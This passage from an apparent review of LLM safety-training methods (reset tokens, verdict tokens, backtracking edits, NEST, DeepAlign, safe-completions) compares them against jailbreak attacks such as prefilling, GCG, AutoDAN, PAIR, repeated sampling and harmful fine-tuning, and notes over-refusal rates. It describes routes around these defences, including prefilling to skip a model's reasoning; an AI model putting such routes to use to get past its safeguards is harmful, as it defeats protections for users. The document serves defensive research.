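| Attack designed for the reset token | 82.0 | 27.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 | 36.5 |

The method did best against prefilling, which closely resembles its training examples. Since the standard models had no recovery examples, the comparison doesn't show how much of this protection comes from the reset token and how much from practice at abandoning a harmful opening.

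The attack designed for this defence is meant to produce harmful text while keeping the reset token's probability below about 0.7 per cent at every position. With about four times the computation usually used for GCG, it succeeded slightly more often than GCG on Llama and slightly less often on Gemma. AutoDAN succeeded more often against both models without targeting the reset token, so the designed attack didn't find the worst case.

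The AutoDAN results also show that a model can reset and still give a harmful answer. Llama reset in 84.5 per cent of its answers to this attack, yet 37 per cent of the attacks succeeded, so at least 21.5 per cent of the answers contained a reset and still ended in harmful text. The attack prompt and the deleted opening both stay in the model's context, so the second attempt can also be harmful. If the provider had sent a fixed refusal after every reset, at most 15.5 per cent of the attacks could have succeeded, but every unnecessary reset on a harmless request would then become an over-refusal.

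Repeated sampling was less of a threat to the reset-trained models than to the standard ones, but it was still serious. With ten random samples per prompt, the standard Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66 per cent of the prompts, while the reset-trained model did so for 16 per cent. For Gemma, the figures were over 80 per cent for the standard model and 39 per cent for the reset-trained one.

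Later methods keep more of the original answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that discarding pages of text because of one toxic phrase is wasteful. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains the model to identify the type of violation and then write a token that controls how far to go back.

### A verdict on each reasoning step

A model that reasons before answering can judge its plan before the user sees anything. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to end each reasoning step with a token that marks the step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. The model marks its final answer the same way, and the provider hides any reasoning or answer marked unsafe.

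A larger reasoning model wrote the training examples, which covered 52,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 520 harmful ones from AdvBench. A safety classifier then improved the labels on the steps. Zhu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the full reasoning and answers, plus a loss that compares the correct token t⁺ with the opposite one t⁻:

L_verdict = − log σ(log π(t⁺) − log π(t⁻)) = − log [π(t⁺) / (π(t⁺) + π(t⁻))]

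If the correct token has a probability of 0.6 and the opposite one 0.2, the loss is about 0.29. It is the same if the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02. The term therefore trains the model only to favor the correct verdict over the opposite one. The model has to learn from the supervised training to write a verdict at all.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for hand-written attack prompts on 100 harmful requests.

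| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46 | 92 | 66 | 92 |
| Reasoning without verdict tokens | 12 | 8 | 52 | 82 |
| Verdict tokens, supervised loss only | 7 | 4 | 36 | 49 |
| Verdict tokens, both losses | 4 | 0 | 17 | 37 |

Reasoning alone accounted for most of the improvement in Llama and Qwen, while Mistral and Vicuna benefited more from the verdicts. The benefit also varied by attack, and Llama was no less robust to PAIR and GCG without the tokens. All of these attacks were transferred, not adapted to the trained models, so they are a weaker test than the attack on the reset token.

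The paper's XSTest results are mixed, although it concludes that the method doesn't cause over-refusal. Llama and Vicuna became more likely to refuse safe questions, while Qwen2.5-14B's rate of full compliance with them rose by 4.8 percentage points.

A verdict is useful only if it is correct. In one failure, the model skipped its usual reasoning, answered a request for a blog post on installing ransomware on cash machines, and marked the harmful answer as safe. A filter that relied on the tokens would have let it through. An attacker might get the same result by prefilling the start of the final answer, so that the model skips the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested neither prefilling nor repeated sampling.

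### A tag at the end of the answer

*Self-Guard* (2023) trains a model to review every answer it writes and add a tag, "harmful" or "harmless", at the end. A simple filter reads the tag and decides whether to release the answer. (A different method with the same name, *Self-Guard* (2026), begins by adding safety instructions around the user's request to a reasoning model.)

Of the methods that control an answer with a token, this one is most similar to the red flag. The model writes the threatening letter in full, and the user gets a refusal only if the provider replaces the letter with one. Since the model judges the complete answer, it may catch a letter that turns threatening only in its last few lines.

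Prefilling can replace a refusal token but not the tag, because the model writes the tag after the prefilled text. The prefilled text could still influence the verdict. An answer might also reach the length limit before the model adds a tag, in which case the provider should block it.

As with the red flag, repeated sampling gives the model more chances to miss a harmful answer. An attacker succeeds when the model complies and wrongly tags its answer as harmless in the same attempt.

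A model may not need special training to give this kind of verdict. *LLM Self Defense* (2023) simply asked a language model whether a finished text was harmful. It reported that this filtered out nearly all the harmful text in tests with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Those models are now old. Later work has applied the same idea to unfinished answers.

### Progressive self-reflection without training

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes a method that pauses a model every 32 tokens and adds a sentence asking whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. The method then compares the probabilities of those two words as the next token. If "harmless" is at least as likely, it removes the question and the model continues. If "harmful" is more likely, it returns to the last point that passed a check and either generates new text or gives a safe fallback.

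The check leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds no tokens to an answer that passes. A failed check discards at most the text written since the last successful check, whereas a reset discards everything. The provider has to run the checks and handle the fallback. Under greedy decoding, a model that goes back to the same text will write the same continuation, so it needs the fallback, random sampling or some other change to produce a different one.

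The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version of HEx-PHI used here appears to supply a harmful opening, which would explain the high starting rate.

| Test | No checks | One check | Checks throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 77.5 | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| GCG | 73.9 | 33.8 | 15.8 |
| PAIR | 28.6 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
| Language games | 88.6 | 85.2 | 46.2 |
| Requests encoded in programming tasks | 96.4 | 92.3 | 60.5 |

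A single check after 32 tokens caught most of the harmful HEx-PHI answers, but did little against disguised requests. If the threat in the letter began at token 150, the fifth check, at token 160, would be the first that could catch it. Even checks throughout the answer failed on nearly half of the language games. Phan and colleagues attribute such failures to the model itself, which can stop only what it recognises as harmful. A model trained to write a verdict token has the same limit, though training might improve its judgement.

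The researchers also tested prefilling directly, by starting the model's reply with ten tokens of a harmful answer. To save time, they trained a small separate network to predict how many checks each request needed. With this network, the attack succeeded 8 per cent of the time on Llama, and summarising a set of harmless conversations took about 4,000 seconds. With one check for every answer, the attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time and the summaries took 4,822 seconds. All the experiments used greedy decoding, so they don't show how well the method withstands repeated sampling.

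Scores on mathematics, summarising and exam questions hardly changed. But few of those tasks resemble harmful requests, and the paper reports no results on XSTest or a similar set, so the method's effect on over-refusal is unclear.

The most relevant results for the trained methods are those for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which had received no safety fine-tuning. Checks throughout the answer cut its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 89.4 to 5.5 per cent. A model can evidently learn to recognise much harmful text from pretraining alone. To show that a trained token is worth the effort, researchers would therefore need to compare it with asking the same model for a verdict, which Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues didn't do. A trained token is clearly faster, because the model can write it without stopping to process an extra question.

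## Safe answers that stay close to the model's own wording

A refusal discards the whole harmful continuation, and a flagged answer still contains the harm. Developers can also train a model on a safe answer that stays close to what it would have written anyway. Some edit only the harmful passage and keep the rest. Others replace the whole answer but choose wording the model was already likely to produce, so many tokens change but the model's probabilities change little.

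### Replacing one passage and carrying on

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), short for "backtracking for safety", trains a model to correct a passage in the middle of an answer. In one example, a user asks how a good leader operates, and a useful answer includes the sentence "He is smart and confident." The model writes a backtrack token, copies the sentence, writes a replace token, gives the correction, "They are smart and confident," and continues the answer as normal. The provider's software uses the copy to identify which passage to remove.

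If h is the harmful passage, s its replacement and z the rest of the answer, the loss is

L_edit = − log π(backtrack, h, replace, s, z | x, answer up to and including h)

The first appearance of h is only context, so the loss teaches the model to copy h but not to start a harmful passage. Recovery examples and reset tokens avoid teaching the model to copy it. Anyone who reads BSAFE's raw output sees the harmful passage twice, so BSAFE depends on the provider's software as much as the red flag does.

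In the hedge letter, the model would copy the dozen threatening tokens, write a dozen about mediation and add two special tokens, for a total of 26 extra tokens. The neighbour would receive a letter with 188 of the original 200 tokens. If the threat ended at token 150, a reset would discard all 150 tokens written so far.

Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a provider can use a logit bias to make one kind of correction more or less frequent. For example, a medical researcher could switch off a policy against medical information and keep the one against racism.

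Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers as training data. Each answer starts normally, then turns harmful, and comes with a correction for every harmful passage. They added ordinary examples from Alpaca and the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, another set of mathematics problems.

The next test used 100 prefilled answers that began helpfully and broke off inside a toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52 per cent of cases after ordinary instruction tuning, 45 per cent after reset training and 9 per cent after BSAFE. On HEx-PHI requests with a harmful opening, BSAFE cut the rate from 61.0 to 5.7 per cent.

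The 36-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but the 100 test answers have the same structure as BSAFE's training data. Resetting had worked well against prefilling in earlier tests, where the whole request was harmful, but it may be a poor fit for a toxic remark inside a useful answer. The evaluation also covers only prefilling, so how BSAFE would do against GCG or PAIR is unknown.

Scores on GSM8K and MATH changed by no more than half a point. This is weak evidence that the method preserves ability, because the training data included questions from both sets. Mathematics is also an easy test, as it was for the red flag. A better test would measure how often the model rewrites harmless sentences about sensitive subjects.

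The backtrack tokens can also protect the model when a customer fine-tunes it. At each position, Sel and colleagues use the loss

L = − α Σ_p π_ref(p) log π(p) − (1 − α) log π(yₜ)

where p runs over the backtrack tokens and π_ref is the BSAFE model before the customer's training. The weight α is 1 if π_ref gives those tokens a combined probability above 0.01, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore learns the customer's text except where the original would have considered a correction, and there it learns to keep the original's probability of correcting.

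They fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples, using either this loss or, for comparison, Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first few tokens. Without prefilling, attack success on HEx-PHI was low for both, at 3.3 per cent with the new loss and 5.3 per cent with the constraint. With a prefilled opening, it rose to 7.7 per cent with the new loss and 80.3 per cent with the constraint.

### Training on the edited tokens alone

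The idea of learning from small corrections predates its use in safety. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, introduced a method called FIGA, which starts with a poor answer from the model and asks ChatGPT to improve it with as few changes as possible. An edit-distance algorithm then compares the two versions and finds the tokens that ChatGPT added, removed or replaced. In its main form, the loss is

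L = − Σ log π(new tokens) + 0.5 · Σ log π(removed tokens)

Each probability is conditional on the request and the earlier tokens of the same version. Tokens that appear in both versions have a weight of zero. In the hedge letter, the loss would raise the probability of the dozen tokens about mediation and lower that of the threatening ones, and the other 188 would not contribute to it. Unlike the red flag loss, FIGA has no KL term to keep the probabilities of the unchanged tokens from shifting.

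The penalty on removed tokens has no lower limit, the same problem Xhonneux and colleagues had with the "away" term in adversarial training. Guo and colleagues dealt with it by penalising a removed token only if the model had given it a probability above about 0.55. When they penalised every removed token, the model's average score across their benchmarks fell from 31.7 before training to 28.1. With the threshold, the score rose to 34.9. Also giving the unchanged tokens some weight lowered it to 33.0.

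FIGA also offers evidence that training on answers close to the model's own can work better than training on higher-rated answers. The revised answers were an average of 39 edits away from the model's own, while the reference answers in the original datasets were 76 edits away. A reward model rated the revisions 1.78 and the references 3.94. Yet training on the revisions gave an average score almost four points higher than the 31.1 from training on the references.

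Two methods from 2024 extended the idea. Reinforcement learning with a minimum editing constraint (RLMEC) trains a second model to correct wrong solutions with few edits, and uses that model's predictions to reward individual tokens. CLAIR builds preference pairs by having a stronger model revise an answer, so the two answers in a pair differ mainly in what the revision improved. Its companion loss, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), controls whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely during training, which DPO does not control.

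None of these methods was seriously tested for safety. RLMEC's experiments covered mathematics and question answering, and CLAIR's main measure was general ability. Guo and colleagues came closest. They trained on some data about harmlessness and tested truthfulness and social bias. TruthfulQA scores rose from 33.7 to 42.0, but one of the two bias measures didn't improve, and Guo and colleagues didn't test harmful requests or attacks. The results support using small edits to teach corrections, but not to defend a model against misuse.

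### Why stock refusals wear off

A target can also stay close to the model's own habits without keeping any of the harmful answer. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

PPL = exp(− (1/n) Σₜ log π₀(yₜ))

Here π₀ is the original model and n is the number of tokens in the answer. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Low perplexity means the original model could easily have written the answer.

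Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are easy to forget because they are outliers, with high perplexity under the original model and little variation between requests. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to a sample of 1,000 harmful requests began "I cannot provide information". In answers to harmless requests, the most common five-word opening appeared about 1 per cent of the time.

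To see what a model learns from such targets, they trained it to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The two targets also affected the weights similarly. For a batch of four harmful requests, the gradient at the output layer had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, compared with 26.2 for a fixed refusal that gave an explanation and 7.3 for answers written for each request. Four requests are a small sample, but the result fits Kim and Kim's finding that fixed openings increase over-refusal.

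The remedy, called Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), uses an instruction-tuned model to write safe answers. It prompts the model to analyse why the request is harmful and then respond appropriately. Most instruction-tuned models would still give a stock refusal, so Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues first weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Before this step, 93.9 per cent of Llama's safe answers opened with a conventional refusal. Afterwards, only 0.2 per cent did, and the average length rose from 36 to 117 words.

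For the threatening letter, a NEST target might explain how a threat would make the dispute worse and suggest mediation. It would keep none of the 200 tokens, so NEST is minimal only in that its targets have low perplexity. NEST resembles the training on rationales alone that Kim and Kim tested, though the main question here is whether safety survives later fine-tuning.

The researchers trained three base models on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless requests, then fine-tuned them on another 10,000 harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful answers on AdvBench at each stage and the perplexity of the trained models' answers under the original model.

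| Model and safety target | After safety training (%) | After further fine-tuning (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned model's answers | 46.5 | 63.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NEST | 28.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B, fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 30.0 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned model's answers | 18.3 | 73.2 | 7.4 |
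| Mistral-7B, NEST | 10.5 | 70.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned model's answers | 37.7 | 68.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEST | 35.1 | 60.6 | 3.6 |

NEST gave the lowest rate of harmful answers at both stages for every model. But its advantage after further fine-tuning often came from its lower starting rate. On Qwen, the rate rose by 29.9 points with NEST and 25.6 points with fixed refusals. NEST had the smallest rise of the three targets only on Llama. After further fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests with every target.

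A second experiment gives better evidence that perplexity affects how well safety lasts. The researchers trained a model with DPO and varied only how they picked the preferred answer from its own safe candidates. After later fine-tuning, the model trained on the lowest-perplexity answers responded harmfully to 58.6 per cent of requests, compared with 65.8 per cent for the model trained on the highest-perplexity answers. Before that fine-tuning, the low-perplexity model had been slightly less safe, with harmful answers to 14.8 per cent of requests against 12.9 per cent. The effect of perplexity seems modest, since its correlation with the loss of safety across all the supervised runs was only 0.28.

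The kind of later training also matters. Fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 60.6 to 16.2 per cent for a Llama model trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7 to 34.2 per cent for the NEST version. NEST didn't reduce over-refusal, though. The NEST model refused 9.6 per cent of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 9.2 per cent for the model trained on fixed refusals.

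Adding a harmful opening before the safe target, as Qi and colleagues do, cut harmful answers after safety training from 23.9 to 15.7 per cent on Mistral with fixed refusals, but raised them from 41.9 to 77.4 per cent on Llama. Qi and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused reliably. The Mistral and Llama models here were base models, which may need to learn to refuse before they can learn to recover from a harmful opening.

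### A safe answer to a nearby request

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the safe answer fit the request even more closely. They rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with much the same wording, let the model answer it, and use that answer as the safe training target for the original request. For example, a model asked for a threatening letter about a hedge would learn to write an ordinary letter about the hedge.

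They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these targets and another on refusals. An attack that hides the request in a programming task succeeded 87.7 per cent of the time after training on refusals and 63.8 per cent after training on relevant answers. For an attack on the model's internal states, the figures were 15.4 and 7.7 per cent. Both models were trained only on harmful requests, so neither would be usable in practice, but the comparison isolates the effect of the target well.

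The full method, DeepAlign, acts on activations. It gives the model a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then the safe answer, and uses the loss

L_detoxify = − a · cos(H₁, S₁ − B₁) − b · cos(H₂, S₂ − B₂)

H is the activations of the model being trained. S and B are the reference model's activations, S for the harmless request and its answer, and B for the harmful text. The subscript 1 marks the last few tokens before the switch to the safe answer, and 2 marks the safe answer. The cosine is highest when H points from the harmful activations towards the safe ones, and a and b weight the two parts. A second term keeps the activations for harmless conversations close to the reference model's.

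On Llama 3, DeepAlign cut the success rate of the programming attack from 89.8 per cent to zero, and that of the attack on internal states from 66.9 to 7.9 per cent. When the team calculated S from refusals instead of relevant answers, the programming attack still never succeeded, but the attack on internal states succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that a model's safety is easier to disable when the model has only one way of being safe.

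DeepAlign also slightly reduced over-refusal. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look toxic, refusals fell from 11.9 to 10.1 per cent, while circuit breakers raised them to 53.7 per cent. However, about 0.5 per cent of DeepAlign's responses contained nonsense. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference between two sets of activations may not correspond to any meaningful state. The model writes the safe text itself, but the loss is designed to move the model's activations a long way on harmful requests, so a low-perplexity target doesn't guarantee a small change in the model.

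### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training also moves away from stock refusals, but it has no term that favours the model's original wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to consult a written safety policy and choose between a direct answer, a safe answer at a general level, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets the reward

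r = h · s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s one for safety, both between 0 and 1.

Suppose the threatening letter scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a firm letter proposing mediation scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so training favours the mediation letter equally whether or not it shares any words with the original.

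The approach targets dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful ends. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, gave full technical details when asked about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, withheld the details even when given the more neutral wording, and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

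OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Much of that gain comes from the scoring, which gives a bare refusal the minimum of 1 and an answer with safety education at least 2.

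Human reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without relying on OpenAI's policy or its automatic graders. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 per cent. However, the automatic graders rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

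When the models failed, safe-completion training made the failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair showed the same tendency. The prompts came from users and weren't optimised attacks, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to methods such as GCG.

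OpenAI's GPT-5 system card confirms that the company used the method in those models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the refusal and makes the text around it more constructive, so the move towards helpful safe answers hasn't made refusals obsolete.

### Where a small edit leaves the harm

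A local edit replaces a harmful passage, but the answers to some harmful requests don't contain one. For example, a user who wants to cut down a neighbour's hedge without permission might ask for a friendly lunch invitation to get the neighbour out of the way. Every sentence of the invitation could be harmless, because the harm lies in its purpose, which only the request reveals.

Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse if a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, even when it could normally share the information. Safe-completion training therefore still depends partly on judging the request, although it puts more emphasis on the answer.

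Editing also becomes inefficient when harmful content is spread throughout the answer. If a 200-token answer had the same share of harmful sentences as the harmful responses in FineHarm, BSAFE would copy about 92 tokens and write about 92 new ones. A reset followed by a 30-token refusal would be shorter, and the edited answer might make little sense.

The most dangerous failure is an edit that improves the tone but keeps the harmful information. Removing an insult from instructions for breaking into a shed doesn't make the instructions safe. Sel and colleagues told their judge to count an answer as harmful if it gave any harmful information, even if it then refused to continue. One example in the judge's prompt is an answer about pirated films with every site's name blanked out. The correct verdict is still "harmful", because the answer tells the user what kind of site to look for.

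Longer safe answers carry a similar risk even when the model writes them from scratch. In one test on 520 harmful requests, 20.8 per cent of answers from the NEST model contained fairly specific harmful detail, compared with 23.5 per cent after training on fixed refusals. For highly specific detail, NEST's rate was higher, at 5.2 per cent compared with 4.0 per cent, but the difference is about six answers and could be chance. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also warn that explaining why an activity is dangerous can reveal a hazard the user didn't know about, and that current safety scores may miss this.

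A developer who trains on edited answers could reduce these risks by checking each finished answer against the request and replacing it with a refusal if it would still help someone cause harm. The safe-completion reward applies a similar check during training, because its safety score covers the whole answer.
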